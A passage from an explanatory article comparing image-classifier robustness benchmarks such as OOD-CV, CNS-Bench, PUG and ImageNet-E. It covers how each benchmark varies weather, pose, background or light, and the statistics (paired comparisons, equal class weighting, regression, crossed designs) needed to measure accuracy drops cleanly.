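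Equal weights also increase the standard error of the context score from 2.0 points to 3.4, and the four buses account for more than half of the variance. Labelling one more bus correctly would raise the equally weighted score by 2.5 points.

The larger edition makes equal weighting more practical. Zhao and colleagues now have 289 buses in unusual contexts, and their weather set includes 54 chairs, 15 dining tables and 12 sofas. Twelve sofas are still too few for a useful score in bad weather.

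### Snow changes more than the weather

Zhao and colleagues chose factors that can each vary independently. Someone staging a scene could change one at a time, but in unstaged photographs several often change together. Snow hides a car's outline, turns the street white and usually comes with a dull sky. Unusual textures often come with unusual subtypes or shapes. A car covered in fur is a custom car, and a shorn sheep is also thinner. ImageNet-X's annotators marked an average of 2.4 differences per photograph.

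Whether these accompanying changes are a problem depends on what the measurement is for. A traffic camera operator wants to know how much accuracy falls when it snows, including the effect of buried bonnets and white roads. An engineer deciding whether to add artificial snowflakes to the training pictures needs the effect of the flakes alone. If snow covers half of each car, subtracting the effect of occlusion would help the engineer but lead the operator to underestimate the drop in accuracy.

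The photographs also differ in ways unrelated to snow. *CNS-Bench* reprints some of OOD-CV's weather photographs and points out one object that is only partly in the frame and another that is partly hidden. Among the training photographs, those from PASCAL VOC tend to be noisier and to show smaller objects than those from ImageNet, so the reference distribution is itself a mixture.

Real photographs also rarely come with a scale of severity. OOD-CV puts a car in a light flurry and a car in a blizzard in the same group. Zhao and colleagues tried to keep pictures that differed "significantly" in one factor, so the strength of each factor depends on what the annotators considered significant. Comparing the performance drops for weather and pose therefore means comparing the effects of two changes of unknown size. ImageNet-ES is an exception, because it records the camera settings for every capture.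 A collector could record visibility in metres for fog, but the strangeness of a car's shape has no obvious unit.

### CNS-Bench: more snow on the same picture

Image generators can supply the missing scale. *CNS-Bench* uses Stable Diffusion 2.0, a diffusion model that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise in steps, guided by text. It covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes. Eight of the changes are styles, such as cartoon or tattoo, and the other six are snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorms.

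1. They taught the generator a new "word" for each class, so that its pictures resembled ImageNet's. A ResNet-50's accuracy on the generated pictures, before any change, rose from 68% to 74%.
2. For every pair of class and change, they trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that moves the generator from "a dog" towards "a dog in heavy snow". This took 1,400 adapters.
3. They multiplied each adapter's weights by a strength from 0 to 2.5. Each series started from the same noise, and they switched the adapter on only for the last 75% of the steps, after the layout had formed. The result is roughly the same dog in the same place with more and more snow.
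4. They filtered out pictures that no longer showed the class, using four similarity checks based on CLIP and DINOv2, and dropped a picture if it failed two.

The filter kept 192,168 of 420,000 pictures, or 32,028 at each of six strengths. People examined 300 of them and found three that didn't show the right class.

Averaged over all 14 changes, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 91% with no change to 89% at strength 1, 80% at strength 2 and 72% at strength 2.5. The ranking of models can depend on the strength. In the painting style, an ordinary ViT beat the other designs at low strength but did worse than them at high strength. Some failures are sudden. For example, many models fail on cartoons at strength 1.5, and the team suggests that the models may be classifying these images as "comic book", which is an ImageNet class.

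The strength scale is only approximate. People could clearly identify the change in only 24% of pictures at strength 1, 76% at strength 2 and 84% at strength 2.5, so the small loss at strength 1 may only reflect how little the pictures had changed. Fog and cartoon changes of the same strength may also differ in severity.

The filter may favour some models. The team excluded networks trained on ImageNet from it to avoid biasing the test of ImageNet classifiers, but they also tested CLIP and DINOv2 models. The ten models whose errors grew least, relative to those of the early network AlexNet, all belong to these two families. These families may be the most robust, since DINOv2 also did well on ImageNet-ES. Or the filter may have removed pictures that they tend to misclassify, much as CounterAnimal's groups depended on one CLIP model's mistakes.

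### Checking generated weather against real weather

To compare their pictures with OOD-CV's, the team generated images of OOD-CV's ten classes in snow, rain and fog. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training photographs and tested it on both sets. They used CLIP to sort 500 of the real weather photographs by type.

| Weather that CLIP detected | Real photographs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
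| Snow | 273 | 70.3 |
| Rain | 74 | 66.2 |
| Fog | 24 | 62.5 |
| Unclear | 129 | 66.7 |

On the generated pictures, accuracy stayed around 95% up to strength 1.5 and then fell, most steeply for fog. Fog is the hardest condition in both sets, but the real set has only 24 fog photographs. The network got 15 of them right, and two more correct answers would have made fog the easiest condition in that set.

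Accuracy was higher on the generated pictures than on the real ones, even at the highest strength. The team attributes this to other properties, such as image quality and object size, that make OOD-CV's weather photographs harder. The "unclear" row supports this explanation, because photographs without clearly recognisable weather were about as hard as those with snow or rain. However, the generated pictures may also be too easy, since the generator tends to draw typical objects and the filter removes doubtful ones. Comparing accuracy on ordinary real photographs with accuracy on unchanged generated ones would show how much of the gap exists before any weather is added.

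### PUG: rendered scenes

Image generators can't yet turn a bus over while leaving the rest of the picture alone, but 3D graphics software can. In *PUG*, Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues (2023) used Unreal Engine, a video game engine, to render realistic scenes from 3D models. Their PUG: Animals set has 215,040 pictures, covering every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles. They argue that NICO++ can't isolate one factor this way because its photographs show a different background each time, so a failure may be due to the object or to the context. In PUG, if a network recognises an elephant on a road but not the same elephant in a museum, the background is responsible.

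PUG: ImageNet is meant for networks already trained on ImageNet. It changes only one factor at a time for 724 objects from 151 ImageNet classes, which takes 88,328 pictures. Rendering every combination of settings would take about 6.6 billion pictures, or more than three years on the team's 64 graphics processors at one second per picture. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the networks.

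| Network | ImageNet photographs | Object turned | Tipped forwards or back | Tilted sideways | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 38.0 | 23.6 | 22.9 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| Swin | 83.6 | 56.9 | 35.3 | 34.2 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 72.8 | 51.8 | 29.0 | 26.4 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 33.0 | 4.3 |

The gap between the ImageNet column and the others mixes the effect of the varied factor with the effect of using rendered objects, which look different from photographs. The table would need a column for the unchanged renderings to separate the two. Comparing two rendered columns is safer. All three networks scored at least 14 points lower when the objects were tipped over than when the same objects were turned while upright.

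### ImageNet-E: editing real photographs

Editing keeps more of the original photograph. *ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) criticises ObjectNet for changing the attributes of objects and the source of the photographs at the same time, so nobody can tell which lowered the scores. The benchmark starts with 4,352 ImageNet photographs of animals from 373 classes and has 11 edited versions of each, 47,872 in total. To move or shrink a bird, the editing program cuts it out along its outline, fills the hole, puts the altered bird back and blends the edges with a diffusion model. It also makes backgrounds plainer or busier.

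A ResNet-50 labelled 92.7% of the originals correctly. Its accuracy fell by 13.4 points when the background became busier and by 21.3 points when the animal shrank to 5% of the picture. Moving the shrunken animal to a random position brought the total drop to 26.5 points, so the new position itself added only about 5 points.

As a control, the team also passed photographs through the diffusion model without asking it to change the background. The ResNet-50 lost 2.0 points and zero-shot CLIP lost 4.9. For CLIP, nearly a third of the 15.3-point loss on busier backgrounds may therefore be damage from the editing. Real photographs have no equivalent control, because nobody can remove only the weather from the scene and photograph a bus in "unusual weather" again with everything else the same.

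Edits are limited to what the photograph contains, so Li and colleagues could rotate a dog within the picture but couldn't show its other side.

### The sets compared

| Set | How the rest is held fixed | What still leaks | Classes | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD-CV | People discard pictures with a second oddity | Class mix, image quality, hidden parts | 10 | Web photographs |
| ImageNet-X | Labels single out the main difference | Other differences, class mix | 1,000 | Web photographs |
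| ObjectNet | Random pose, viewpoint and room | Hands, clutter, small objects | 313 | Phone photographs in real homes |
| iLab-20M | Same toy on a turntable | Very little, but few kinds of pose | 15 | Toys and printed scenes |
| CounterAnimal | Same kind of animal, other background | Season, pose, choice by CLIP's mistakes | 45 | Wildlife photographs |
| FOCUS | Labels for time, weather and place | Class mix, unlabelled differences | 10 | Web photographs |
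| ACDC | Same street on another day | Traffic, leaves, windscreen | 19 | Real driving |
| ImageNet-ES | Same picture taken again | Effects of the screen and the dark room | 200 | Photographs of a screen |
| CNS-Bench | Same starting noise, adjustable change | Generator's habits, filter | 100 | Generated pictures |
| PUG: ImageNet | Same 3D object, one setting changed | Rendered look | 151 | Game graphics |
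| ImageNet-E | Same photograph, edited | Traces of editing | 373 | Altered photographs |

Unusual backgrounds, bad light and bad weather lower accuracy in both real and synthetic sets, but which factor is worst is less consistent. Light is the hardest factor in PUG for every network tested, and night is the hardest condition in ACDC, but CLIP lost no accuracy at night in FOCUS. Tipping an object over is among the most damaging changes in PUG, whereas unusual pose is the mildest factor in OOD-CV-v2.

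Much of this disagreement probably comes from how strongly each set varies its factors. Many of OOD-CV's unusual poses are probably ordinary views of upright objects, while some of PUG's light settings are so extreme that CLIP's accuracy fell to 4%. A ranking of factors from either kind of set depends on how far the researchers changed each one, as the reversed order in OOD-CV's two editions also suggests.

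### Better comparisons and what they require

Matched pairs allow a paired comparison, which removes the class mix and most differences between objects. Suppose 500 scenes have an ordinary and a foggy photograph each, and a network gets 85% of the ordinary ones right and 69% of the foggy ones. What matters is the pairs in which the network's two answers differ. If it is right only on the ordinary photograph in b pairs and only on the foggy one in c pairs, then with n pairs

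drop = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

With b = 95 and c = 15, the drop is 16 points, with a standard error of 2.0 points. Two unrelated sets of 500 photographs with the same scores would give a standard error of 2.6 points and would need about 1.75 times as many photographs to match the pairs' precision. Pairing requires a second photograph of every scene, which ACDC already has.

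Weighting classes equally requires no new photographs if every class already has enough. With 50 photographs per class and an accuracy of about 75%, the standard error is 6 points for one class but 1.9 points for the average over ten classes.

Where nobody can retake the photographs, labelling every factor in every picture makes a statistical adjustment possible. In a logistic regression, a researcher estimates how each property changes the odds of a mistake while the others stay the same:

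log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b(class) + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of a mistake, and each x is 1 if the picture has that property and 0 if not. The number b₁ estimates the effect of the first property among pictures with the same class and the same other labels. This regression could be fitted to either ImageNet-X or FOCUS. Idrissi and colleagues published all the ticks for ImageNet-X's 50,000 test photographs, although they calculated their error ratios from one top factor per photograph. FOCUS has three labels on every picture.

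Regression can separate the effects of labelled properties only if those properties sometimes occur separately. Suppose, in another invented example, that 450 of 500 snowy pictures also have an unusual background, compared with 50 of 500 pictures without snow. Accuracy starts at 90%, snow alone lowers it by 5 points, and an unusual background lowers it by 10. The snowy pictures score 76% and the others 89%, so snow appears to lower accuracy by 13 points. Comparing only pictures with the same kind of background recovers the true 5 points on average, but the estimate depends on two groups of only 50 pictures and has a standard error of about 4 points, so a thousand pictures are too few to detect the effect reliably. If snow always came with an unusual background, no regression could separate the two effects. Regression also can't adjust for properties that nobody labelled.

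Crossed designs avoid the problem by including every combination of the factors, as PUG: Animals does. Snow then occurs equally often with each background, and researchers can also measure whether two factors together reduce accuracy more than expected from their separate effects. The number of pictures multiplies with each added factor, so when there are many settings, ObjectNet's random assignment is a substitute that needs fewer pictures.

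A small crossed design is practical with real photographs of household objects. Photographing 50 objects in every combination of four poses, four rooms and two kinds of light takes 1,600 photographs, or about 40 hours at ObjectNet's rate of about a minute and a half per photograph. The design would not cover large objects such as buses.
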